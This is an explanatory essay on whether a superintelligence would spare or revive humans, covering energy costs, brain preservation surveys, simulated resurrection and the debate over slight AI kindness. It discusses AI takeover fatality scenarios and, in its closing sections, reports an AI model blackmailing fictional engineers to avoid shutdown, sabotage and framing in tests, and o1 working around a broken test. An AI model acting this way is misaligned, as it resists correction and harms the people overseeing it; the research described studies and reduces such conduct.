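# Would advanced minds preserve or revive humans out of mercy, and would they owe it if it were cheap?

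## What is being asked, and where the question came from

A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or otherwise, that far exceeds humans in nearly every ability. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of building one, lists economic, scientific and military ability among these. Humans probably could not force such a mind to help them or offer it much in return. If it also controlled about as much energy as a star produces, it could keep everyone now living alive with a tiny share of its resources, and it might be able to bring back some of the dead. Such help is ordinarily called mercy, which can mean either compassion towards someone in one's power or leniency towards someone who deserves worse. Writers on artificial intelligence, life extension and moral philosophy have asked whether a superintelligence would show humans mercy, and whether it would be wrong not to.

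The answer depends heavily on what the mind wants. An AI is misaligned if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, uses the word only for an AI that goes egregiously against its developer's intentions while no other group of humans controls it. Under either definition, the AI could be hostile to people, indifferent to them or slightly well disposed, and much of the argument about its conduct concerns the difference between indifference and slight goodwill. A humane superintelligence, by contrast, values the lives of individual people for their own sake, roughly as a good person does. It could be a machine that someone built, or it could be humanity's own descendants, if their abilities had grown far beyond ours and they still valued people in this way.

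### A prediction, a duty and a judgement

Whether a superintelligence would help humans depends on how minds form their preferences and how many resources helping would take. If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt would expect about half of the people then living to die, and he puts the chance of literal human extinction at around 25 percent. He calls the topic very speculative and his notes low-effort. These predictions don't depend on whether the AIs would owe anyone anything.

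Predicting whether an advanced mind would preserve or revive humans doesn't settle whether it ought to, since people often fail to do their duty. The second question requires moral premises. One could hold that anyone who can save a life with very little sacrifice must do so, or that such a rescue is supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to omit. One could also doubt that duties bind a mind very unlike a human one.

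If a superintelligence let humanity die, how should we judge it? Judging an agent takes more than finding that it failed to do its duty. A lifeguard who never hears a swimmer shout fails to save the swimmer but isn't callous, and a tide that drowns someone hasn't wronged anybody. The superintelligence might be like the lifeguard, the tide, or a man on the beach who heard the shout and kept reading his newspaper.

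People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. They commonly predict, for example, that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is large and sparing Earth would mean giving up very little of it. Yudkowsky (2024) attacks this inference in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He points out that the businessman Bernard Arnault has $170 billion and will not send a stranger $77, which is about the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Even when an act is easy, the agent still has to want to do it. The comparison is fair, but it bears only on the prediction. It doesn't settle whether Arnault ought to pay if the $77 would save eight billion people from death, or what to think of him if he refused.

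People can also mistake a moral judgment for a forecast. A reader who finds it monstrous that a mind would let everyone die rather than spare a little sunlight may come to expect, for that reason alone, that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *You Only Live Twice* (2008) comes close to this. In it he urges readers to sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope of later revival. He argues that signing up expresses some hope in the future, because people today value life more than people in the Middle Ages did and the trend may continue. But he adds that if he thought the future would throw away lives it could easily save, he would try to change that, so he treats the future's kindness as something the living have to work for. His hope in 2008 is compatible with his pessimism in 2024, because the hope was for a civilisation that still values persons and the pessimism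 is about a mind that has no interest in them.

### Preserving the living and reviving the dead

Preserving means keeping living people from dying, in their bodies or in another form they would accept. Reviving means bringing back someone who has died, from a preserved brain or other surviving information. An argument for one does not automatically support the other. Unlike the living, the dead cannot say what they want and have no life in progress to lose, and philosophers disagree about whether revival could benefit them at all.

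Preserving the living and reviving the dead also differ in what happens if the mind makes no effort. The dead would stay dead, but a mind that builds on the scale of a solar system would endanger the living. Greenblatt lists industrial expansion among the main ways a takeover could kill people. The AIs might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for material, killing humans as a by-product. So preserving the living is partly a matter of not killing them, while reviving people who died long before the mind existed is only a matter of rescue. Most people regard the requirement not to kill as stricter than the requirement to rescue.

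The other form that people might accept is usually an upload, a person's mind run on a computer from a scan or reconstruction of the brain. Whether an upload would be the same person or only a copy with the same memories is an old dispute. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection*, distinguish two meanings of "the same". Informational identity measures how similar two minds are. Observer identity concerns whether the copy will be *me*, and on their account no measurement could detect it. Greenblatt avoids the problem by relying on consent. In his tally, a person survives uploading if they would, on reflection, have been content with the resulting upload, and uploading someone who would have objected counts as a death. So does rewiring a person's preferences without informed consent, for example to make everyone highly approving of the AI. The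 test is workable, but under it, oddly, two people could go through the same procedure with the same result, and one would count as alive and the other as dead because they held different opinions about it.

The line between the two acts also depends on when a person is dead, and medicine has moved that point before. In *Information-Theoretic Death*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposes a criterion that no advance in medicine would move, an idea he first published in 1992. It counts a person as dead only when the brain structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover them even in principle. Merkle compares the brain to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working at once, but the data are still on the disk, and with enough effort someone could restore the machine with its contents intact. Burning the disk and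 stirring the ashes would destroy the data, as cremation destroys the structures in a brain.

A person can be legally or clinically dead without being dead by this criterion. A court may declare a sailor dead who is alive on a desert island. A patient who has refused resuscitation is clinically and legally dead once the heart stops, even if doctors could have restarted it. Merkle notes that researchers can still identify synapses and neurons several hours after blood stops flowing, and infers that the person is not yet dead in the information-theoretic sense.

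The definition matters because "death" also marks the point at which the moral obligation to care for a patient ends. If a frozen person is not dead, then reviving them is closer to finishing a course of treatment than to resurrection, and throwing the body away is abandonment. Merkle reaches this result by assuming that a sufficiently detailed description of a brain captures everything that makes the person, but not everyone accepts that assumption. Someone who thinks a person ends when consciousness is interrupted for good, or who believes in a soul, will define death differently. Turchin and Chernyakov object from the opposite side, arguing that no information is ever permanently lost because the same pattern could turn up again in a large enough universe, just as nobody can destroy the number 137. That seems to stretch the idea too far to be useful, because a rescuer could not tell which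 of all possible patterns was the right one.

Brain preservation tries to stop the loss in time. In cryonics, the older form, technicians replace much of the body's fluid with chemicals that prevent ice crystals and then store the body or head in liquid nitrogen. In a statement quoted by Inside Science, the American provider Alcor describes cryonics as the belief that nobody is really dead until the brain's information is lost. Other methods fix the tissue chemically. Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit, charges $45,000 for this and calls it the best procedure for keeping the brain's structure. Merkle cites a hybrid technique whose developers fixed rabbit and pig brains with an aldehyde, slowly introduced antifreeze and cooled them to −135 °C for indefinite storage. *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* proposes to treat all these methods as one field that aims to preserve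 the structure that holds memory and personality, at whatever temperature.

Nobody has revived a preserved person, so estimates of the chances are opinion. McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 US physicians how likely preservation under ideal conditions is to keep enough neural information for revival. The median answer was 25.5 percent. About 28 percent found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could enable revival, while 47 percent found it somewhat or very implausible. Most physicians do not study how brains store memories. Respondents who already knew about preservation gave higher estimates, which could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm. The survey mainly shows that many doctors do not dismiss the idea. Even a perfectly preserved brain would only make revival possible, and someone would still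 have to want to revive the person.

### Where the question came from

Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and Orthodox philosopher, called on humanity to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Vice's *The Proto-Communist Plan to Resurrect Everyone Who Ever Lived* recounts that he named this the "common task" and wanted people to colonise space to house the resurrected. His followers, the cosmists, believed that the living have a responsibility to the dead much like their responsibility to the sick.

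In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, proposed freezing the newly dead until medicine could repair them. According to EBSCO, Evan Cooper had founded the first cryonics organisation in 1963, and in 1967 James Bedford, a 73-year-old psychologist, became the first person to go into cold storage. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler expected a mind with unlimited computing power to bring everyone back by simulation at the end of the universe.

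Fedorov, Ettinger and Tipler all hoped that whoever had the power to revive the dead would also want to. The dispute that began in 2023 does not assume this, and it was first about whether a superintelligence would spare the living. Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gave several reasons why a superintelligence might kill people, including that people who had built one could build a rival. Critics replied that sparing humans would take so few resources that even slight concern for them might be enough. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight followed in 2024. In 2025 Greenblatt called it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die in a takeover. That same year, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* included the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with the answer "Not in the way that matters."

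### The solar mind

A single imagined case brings these strands together. Suppose that one mind, the "solar mind", has surrounded the Sun with collectors and controls its entire output, roughly two billion times the light that reaches Earth. It has no rivals and answers to nobody. Three groups of people are, or may be, within its reach.

Eight billion people are alive. Each body runs on about 100 watts, and each head holds all the information needed to keep that person going. Their problem is time, because the collectors will block the daylight unless the mind leaves a gap or provides for them in some other way.

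Fortune (2024) put the number of people frozen worldwide at around 500. The law counts them as dead, but by Merkle's criterion some may not be, depending on how quickly the technicians arrived and how well the chemicals worked. They can stay in storage for centuries if someone keeps them cold.

More than 100 billion people have died since the species began, and nearly all their bodies have decayed or burned. A few left letters, portraits or recordings, and many more left some of their genes in descendants, but most left nothing that anyone could now connect with a name. The solar mind would have to reconstruct them, and a star's power may not be enough. Turchin and Chernyakov rank methods of resurrection by the energy an AI would command. In their ranking, an AI with the resources of a planet could revive frozen patients, and one with the resources of a star could revive people who left rich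 digital records. Reviving people about whom only part of the information survives would require an AI the size of a galaxy.

The case leaves open what the solar mind wants. It may be humane, misaligned with no interest in people, or misaligned but with a slight regard for them.

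## What it would cost to keep humans alive or bring them back

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of it, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions, so Earth's share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun. This is r²/4d², where r is Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres and d is the distance of about 150 million kilometres. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the same ratio under the question *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, but the percentage printed beside it is a hundred times too high and should be 0.000000045 percent.

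Feeding people takes much less energy than lighting their planet. At 100 watts each, eight billion bodies use 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. The Sun's output in one second could power them all for 15 million years. People would need more sunlight than these figures suggest, because they eat food and plants waste most of the light that reaches them. Even if only a thousandth of the light ended up as food, feeding everyone would take about a two-hundredth of the sunlight that now falls on Earth.

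The same calculation can be done for everyone ever born. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that number at about 117 billion. It starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and applies assumed birth rates to each period since, though it acknowledges that no population data exist for more than 99 percent of that time. It says its estimate may be too low, and Scientific American's article of the same title finds it far too low. Even if the true count were ten times higher, the bodies of everyone ever born would need only about three parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

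| What the solar mind would supply | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 terawatts | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Light to grow food for 8 billion, if a thousandth becomes food | 800 terawatts | 1 in 480 billion |
| 117 billion bodies at 100 watts | 11.7 terawatts | 1 in 33 trillion |
| 8 billion bodies at 100 watts | 0.8 terawatts | 1 in 480 trillion |

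These calculations assume a fixed population. If a population of eight billion grew by 1 percent a year, their bodies would need the Sun's whole output in about 3,400 years. Keeping alive the people who exist now would take a small, steady supply of resources, but a promise to keep all their descendants alive as well, however many there were, would eventually require more than any fixed supply could provide.

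### The price of a delay

For an AI that means to spread beyond the solar system, keeping humans alive would take some energy, but the lost time would matter more. Working around people, rather than wrecking their habitat, would slow its expansion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a 2023 reply to Soares that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts it at probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

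Delay loses resources because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts this loss at about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. This fits with Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could ever reach. He thinks that preserving Earth would also take less than a billionth, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. He places a shelter, where people stay alive while the AI boils the oceans outside, between these two. So a mind that kept humans alive with as few resources as possible would probably not leave them Earth.

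Ord's figure assumes that nobody else is competing for the galaxies. If other civilisations started a billion light years away in every direction, and everyone expanded at close to the speed of light, they would meet halfway, 500 million light years out. If one of them started a year late, the meeting point would move half a light year towards it, a billionth of the distance. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the latecomer would lose about three billionths of its territory, which is fifteen times Ord's figure but still very small.

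There are roughly 10²¹ stars within reach, so losing one part in 60 billion means losing about 17 billion stars, or two for every person now alive. A mind that judges this loss as a proportion of the total would barely notice it, but one that cares equally about every star would weigh eight billion people against everything it could have done with those 17 billion stars.

### What the fractions leave out

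All these fractions compare what humans need with what the AI will have in the end, but the AI has to decide at the beginning, when it has only Earth. As *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out, the oceans could readily cool its computers and the ground could supply material for its probes. Human industry runs on about 20 terawatts. If an AI had just taken control of that much power, the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use would be 4 percent of its supply, rather than one part in 480 trillion. A patient mind with a secure future could ignore this, since it would soon have so much more.

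Delay would matter much more to an impatient AI. If it discounted the future by 1 percent a year, as a cautious investor might, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200, which is fifty million times the loss from receding galaxies. Greenblatt lists impatience among the cases where a very slight wish to keep people alive would not be enough. He adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to take over and more reason to make deals with humans.

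An AI could lose even more by protecting people if it has competitors. Suppose several AIs are racing to expand, and each can double its industry every month. One that paused for a month to protect people would end up half the size of its rivals and might then lose everything to them. If they all paused together, the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing, but they would need a way to enforce the agreement. The solar mind doesn't have this problem because it has no rivals, but an AI in the middle of a takeover might.

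Small jobs also take attention. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny goals that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because organising them takes more effort than they seem to justify. He thinks it unlikely that an AI would want to spare people and never get round to it. He sensibly reasons that an AI already planning industry across a whole solar system could add one more item to the plan fairly easily.

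Leaving Earth in daylight would take more than giving up the sunlight that reaches it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky counts only the light that would pass through a hole in the collectors around the Sun. But the collectors would probably form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate panels that each orbit the Sun, and panels nearer the Sun move faster than Earth does. A panel at half Earth's distance would complete an orbit in about 129 days and pass between Earth and the Sun roughly every 200 days. The mind would have to keep turning such panels edge-on or steering them aside for as long as it wanted Earth to have daylight.

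Heat is the other difficulty. A swarm has to give off as much energy as it absorbs, mostly as infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions from inside Earth's orbit, Earth would receive about as much heat from the panels as it now receives from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* concludes that the mind could probably solve both problems but would have to make an effort. That seems right, so a mind that wanted to save people with few resources would have another reason to move them somewhere else.

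### People whose brains were preserved

Energy matters even less for the preserved dead. Once revived, the 500 or so people now in cold storage would need about 50 kilowatts in total, less than a family car's engine can deliver. Repairing or scanning their brains would take more energy, but nobody can say how much because nobody knows how to do it. The main uncertainty is whether their brains still hold the information that made them who they were.

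Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists to assume that a laboratory animal's brain had been preserved with aldehyde and antifreeze, and that the procedure had worked perfectly. The respondents gave a median probability of 41 percent that the brain would retain enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

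Some memories are a long way from a whole mind, so the researchers also asked about whole brain emulation, a digital copy that behaves just as the original brain did. The median estimate was a 40 percent chance that someone could in theory make an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories, given a complete map of its brain and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. The estimate rose to 62 percent with added recordings from that animal's own brain cells, made before it died. A dying person who wanted to improve the odds might therefore want such recordings as well as good embalming, although nobody can yet make them for a whole human brain.

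Respondents disagreed sharply on the question about memories. Their answers clustered near 10 percent and 75 percent, so few were close to the median of 41 percent. The median was 30 percent among specialists in memory storage and 50 percent among the other neuroscientists, though that difference could be due to chance. Of those the researchers reached, only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others replied.

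The same three researchers also ran the survey of doctors, whose median answer was about 25 percent. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* describes an elderly patient who was preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to its synapses, the connections between neurons. The survey asked how likely it was that "a significant amount" of the information needed for memory and personality remained, such that revival might be technologically possible even in the distant future. A popular summary by one of the researchers, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, describes this as the probability that the patient "could eventually be revived". That is a little stronger than what the doctors answered, since they were asked only whether revival might be possible, not whether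 it would ever happen.

Real patients rarely get such good treatment. Technicians generally have to wait by law until the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, and in that time clots form and cells begin to break down. The survey figures therefore apply better to a carefully preserved future patient than to the 500 people already in storage. A superintelligence could probably revive any of those 500 whose information survives, using a trivial share of its resources, but more resources would not help where the information is gone.

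### People who left only records

Many people who die today leave thousands of messages, photographs and recordings. Some writers hope that a superintelligence could rebuild a person from these. In *You Only Live Twice* (a paper, not Yudkowsky's essay of the same name), Alexey Turchin describes one method, which starts with a general model of a human mind, adds the dead person's known memories, and adjusts the model until it behaves as they did. He expects the result to be a rough likeness, something like a very advanced chatbot.

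In *How many persons can there be* (2012), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg estimates how much information a better likeness would need. He calculates how many bits, or yes-or-no answers, it would take to single out the right brain from all possible human brains. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. The neurons form about 5 × 10²¹ possible pairs, and specifying which pairs the synapses connect takes about 23 petabits, a petabit being 10¹⁵ bits. People lose connections all the time without becoming somebody else, so Sandberg assumes that two brains with 90 percent of their connections in common produce the same person. This lowers the total only to 20 petabits.

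People reveal information far more slowly than that. Spoken conversation carries a few bits a second, and written English about one bit per character. Someone who left ten million words, more than most novelists publish, would leave about 60 million bits, or three billionths of what is needed. A DNA sample would add only about 160 million more, since genes specify little of the brain's wiring. A recording of every movement a person made would have to run for 63,377 years if each second yielded 10,000 bits of new information, and for more than 600 years if each second yielded a million.

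Sandberg's total may be much too high, because it counts the ways a brain could be wired, and there may be far fewer distinguishable people than wirings. He also calculates that scores on the five standard personality traits, each measured to the nearest percent, would take just 33 bits. That is too few, because two people with identical scores can speak different languages, hold opposite political views and remember different lives. Nobody knows where the right number lies between 33 bits and 20 petabits.

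Whatever that number is, each bit missing from the records doubles the number of candidates who fit the evidence equally well. If 100 bits are missing, about as much information as a hundred characters of English, there are 10³⁰ candidates. Sandberg suggests that a sufficiently powerful future mind might find it simpler to simulate every possible past human than to look for particular ones. But running 10³⁰ candidates at 100 watts each would take the output of about 260,000 Suns. Using the output of every star it could reach, the mind could cover about 150 missing bits, or a sentence or two of English. Making its computers a thousand times more efficient would add only ten more bits.

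Even then it would have many candidates, including the right person, and no way to tell which one that was. A more intelligent mind can find evidence that others overlooked and rule out candidates who do not fit it. But when the remaining candidates all fit the surviving evidence, more thinking will not show which of them once lived.

### Simulating the whole past

The most ambitious proposals try to get round the shortage of records by simulating everybody together. Jacob Cannell set out an early version in 2012 in *Resurrection through simulation*. A superintelligence would simulate Earth's history forwards, forcing the simulation to agree with all the surviving evidence, and so recreate the people who lived through it. Cannell estimates that this would take a hundred billion virtual brains. The surroundings would take less computing power, because the computer would need to draw only as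 much detail as the inhabitants could observe, as video games already do.

Turchin develops the idea into a procedure:

1. The AI gathers every trace of the past, from texts, films and brain scans to DNA in graves and fragments that microscopic machines dig out of the soil.
2. It simulates history from known starting conditions and steers events towards known results, so that Homer, for example, has to write the Iliad. It invents people who left no trace at random, or fills their places with figures that have no minds.
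3. When someone dies in the simulation, it saves the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and calculates only their effects on the person.
5. At the end it has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It wakes them in a second simulation that resembles the afterlife they expected, and gradually teaches them where they really are.

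Simulating everyone at once saves work, because the life of one person includes parts of the lives of thousands of others. It also gets more out of each piece of evidence, since if a town had a tower, everybody who lived there knew about it and somebody built it. Turchin claims that even a physical re-enactment, with living bodies instead of software, would need no more than one solar system. He gives no calculation for this, and in his ranking with Chernyakov, bringing back people with incomplete records takes an AI the size of a galaxy.

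One objection is that history is too chaotic for anyone to recompute a medieval farmer's thoughts, just as the weather is too chaotic to forecast a few weeks ahead. Cannell replies that forecasting a particular future is hard, but when simulating the past we already know roughly where events ended up, so the simulation only needs to fill in a likely path. This reply works if the aim is to produce a believable history, but not if it is to recover the actual one, because enormous numbers of different histories lead to the same surviving records, and in most of them the farmer is a different man.

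Even a mind with a star's energy would struggle to collect the missing evidence. Physical processes may never destroy information completely, but they scatter it widely. Light that left Earth a thousand years ago is now a thousand light years away, and nothing can overtake it. A commenter on Cannell's essay proposed building a telescope as wide as the outer solar system to catch the faint light that dust between the stars reflects back. Even if it worked, it would show what people looked like but not how their brains were wired. Cannell considers it impractical to trace every atom and photon back to where it was, and thinks it unnecessary, because a partial match would be a partial success. When someone pointed him to Sandberg's figures, he replied that Sandberg was asking for far too exact a copy. He suggested that much of what defines a person is in their inner voice, which is compact.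 That may be true, but people say aloud only a fraction of what they think, so most of the inner voice is lost as well.

Turchin concedes that much of the past can't be recovered. He writes that we will never know whether Tsar Alexander I joined the plot to kill his father. His solution relies on many universes existing. Suppose Bob wants to revive a friend but can't remember whether his surname was Smith or Simpson. He lets a random quantum event decide and gets Simpson, although the real friend was Smith. In another universe, a different Bob, whose friend really was called Simpson, does the same and gets Smith. If enough Bobs do this, everyone is revived in some universe. This requires a lot of faith in other universes and the people who live there. It also doesn't help any particular Bob find out whether the man he revived is his friend.

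The shortage of evidence affects nearly everyone who has died. By PRB's count, 55 billion people had been born by the year 1, and about 104 billion by 1900. Of the 12.5 billion born between 1900 and 2022, nearly eight billion were still alive in 2022. So only about 4 percent of the dead were born in the age of film, sound recording and mass paperwork, and many of those left little more than an entry in a register. Turchin expects uncertainty to grow exponentially with distance in time, until there is too little data for the simulation.

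### Who would be cheap to save

It is fair to call keeping the present population alive cheap if the mind is patient, has no dangerous rivals, and either limits the number of people or expects it to stay small. By the time the solar mind has enclosed the Sun, it has no rivals to hurry it, so it probably meets the first two conditions. An AI still fighting for control of Earth might meet neither, and most of the danger to people would come in that period. Keeping people in a shelter or a computer would also take far fewer resources than keeping them on a planet with oceans and a sky.

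Reviving a well-preserved person would probably take few resources too, if the neuroscientists who gave the higher estimates are right about how brains store memories. The mind would have to develop the technique only once, and reviving each further patient would then take little extra work.

For everyone else, the mind would need few resources to make people who fit the surviving records, but for most of the dead that would mean a plausible stranger with the right language, tools and gods. No amount of resources would let it tell which of 10³⁰ equally plausible farmers had died of fever in the spring of 1340. Whether even a very close likeness would be the same person is also disputed.

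## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough to spare them

Even if a superintelligence could keep everyone alive with a billionth of its resources, it would need some reason to use that billionth on people. Yudkowsky illustrated this by noting that Bernard Arnault doesn't send people $77, and he and Soares use smaller examples in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* Almost nobody keeps a pile of 41 stones in the house, though almost anybody could, and hardly anyone puts out the little sugar that would keep the nearest anthill permanently well fed.

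Readers of Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in question. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. But towards the end of the essay, Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Arnault may have plenty of other goals, including charitable ones. If he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy than that.

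The comparison therefore refutes the inference that Earth would be safe because the solar system is large. It does not settle whether a superintelligence would take any interest in people. The readers who defended Arnault were arguing about that question, since they thought that he does have some interest in strangers and that an AI might too.

A commenter on the essay replied with a speech by an imagined superintelligence, GPT-100. It says that if it gives humans an Earth, then GPT-99, GPT-98 and all the earlier models will want one too, and it asks why humans have a better claim. The number of claimants is not much of an obstacle, because a million of them could each get as much sunlight as Earth does using 0.045 percent of the Sun's output. It is harder to say why humans have a better claim. A mind that helps some beings and not others needs a rule for choosing them, and it would not follow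 a rule that includes humans unless it already cared about something humans have.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the mind would want all the sunlight it could get. He argues that companies train AIs to solve hard problems, and that solving them takes persistence. In one of OpenAI's 2024 tests, its model o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model searched the network, found a way to restart the software and made it output the answer. The chess program Stockfish defends every pawn although it has no emotions, and a version that gave up a few pawns would be no simpler to build. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI had a hundred different wants, more energy could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little further. That seems right, but one of those wants might concern people, and the main opposing argument starts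 from that possibility.

### One part in a trillion

Christiano argued in 2023 that a very small amount of concern would be enough to spare humans. He meant concern for whether existing weaker agents get what they themselves want, and he measured it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to this. Soares named the trait pseudokindness, because "kindness" suggests a good deal more. Christiano thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of existing weak agents. People kill cows when they benefit from it, but they would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain.

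An AI that gave only a trillionth of its resources to pseudokindness could still spare us, because that is roughly what it would take to keep everyone as uploads. Christiano says a billionth would be enough to let people keep their bodies.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect an AI to have at least a slight concern for humans. Minds produced by a messy selection process tend to have many separate preferences, and the more they have, the more likely one of them is kind. Selection also does almost nothing to remove a preference that uses so few resources. Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 percent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to this concern. He found this strange because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, devote more than a millionth of theirs.

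A single example can be strong evidence. Suppose there are two theories about what share of evolved intelligent species have some pseudokindness. The share is half under the first theory and one in a thousand under the second. Someone who gave the first theory a 10 percent chance should raise that to about 98 percent after finding the trait in the only species we can examine.

This works only if the example was not chosen because it has the trait. Critics compare Christiano to a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Humans would make this mistake if they reasoned that AIs will probably like art because humans do, since humans who didn't like art would never have thought to ask about it. Christiano replies that any species that builds an AI would want to know whether the AI was going to kill it, even a species with no kindness at all. This is a good reply, but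 the calculation is about species that evolved, and companies make AIs by a different process. One participant in the discussion came away thinking that kind aliens were more likely than they had supposed, but that kind AIs were still unlikely.

Soares doubts that humans are a good example. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien species would also want to improve it rather than just give it what it wanted. Wildlife conservation fits his description fairly well, since people work hard to keep species from going extinct but do little for individual animals. The treatment of farm animals is worse for Christiano's case, because humanity spends much more on raising and eating them than on anything they would want for themselves.

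Christiano answered that ordinary people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated it. He argued that an AI would not need a perfect theory of human wishes to notice that people don't want to die. Soares partly accepted this. By the end of the exchange he thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and change them in some way it preferred, although he still thought it more likely that people would be dead.

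### Whether training would produce concern

According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will be kind because human kindness came from accidents in our history. Our ancestors had to trade favours and were not clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. They lived among allies, so they benefited from being nice to whoever was nearby. They understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. They came to believe in gods and in objective morality. Evolution had little time to keep shaping them once they were intelligent. In this summary, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens have perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind and that AIs trained by present methods have practically none.

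Whether the list supports him depends on how the items combine. If kindness needed ten accidents, each with an even chance of happening, only one species in 1,024 would have it. If each accident merely added a little kindness, most species would get some from one source or another. The total would also vary less between species than any single item, by a factor of about three for ten independent items of equal weight. Christiano thinks the items add up, and nothing in the list suggests that without religion, for example, humans would have had no concern for others at all. A longer list therefore makes kindness seem less accidental.

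He also lists things that might make an AI kind. It learns by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and then its trainers reward it for seeming kind to them. These look at least as favourable to kindness as the pressures on our ancestors. Yudkowsky expects such pressures to produce something other than kindness. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat because it helped them survive, and that taste led them to invent ice cream. An AI that learned to please its trainers might similarly end up wanting something that resembled pleased humans but involved no humans.

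An AI can also learn about kindness without becoming kind. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?* says that it does, but that this doesn't help much. It compares the AIs to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of Hamlet than the complete works of Shakespeare, but will still never produce even the first act. An AI that predicts text has to learn how people use the word "friendship", but it could know this without wanting friends. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating niceness as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time may do so for many reasons, most of which would not lead it to give people 95 percent, or even a billionth, of what a nice person would give them.

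Christiano found one point on the sceptical side persuasive. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were still fairly stupid and then more or less stopped, whereas companies keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a handicap in that later training, enough training would remove it. Whether it would be a handicap depends on what the companies reward. Penalising an AI for sparing a competitor in a simulated market would push it to stop sparing competitors, but training it on mathematics would not.

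### What experiments on training have found

Nobody can train a superintelligence to see how it would treat humanity, but researchers can check whether good behaviour that a model learns in one setting appears in another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this on the company's AI model, Claude. An earlier version of Claude had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to stop them from shutting it down. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three invented situations, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

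Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct surprisingly little, from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 percent.

The researchers then trained the model on examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the AI itself faces no temptation. The model did just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent,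 although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind.

These results count against the idea that training can only teach a model to behave well in situations it has practised. They also show that practice can make a model look safer on a test than it is elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations close to the blackmail test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

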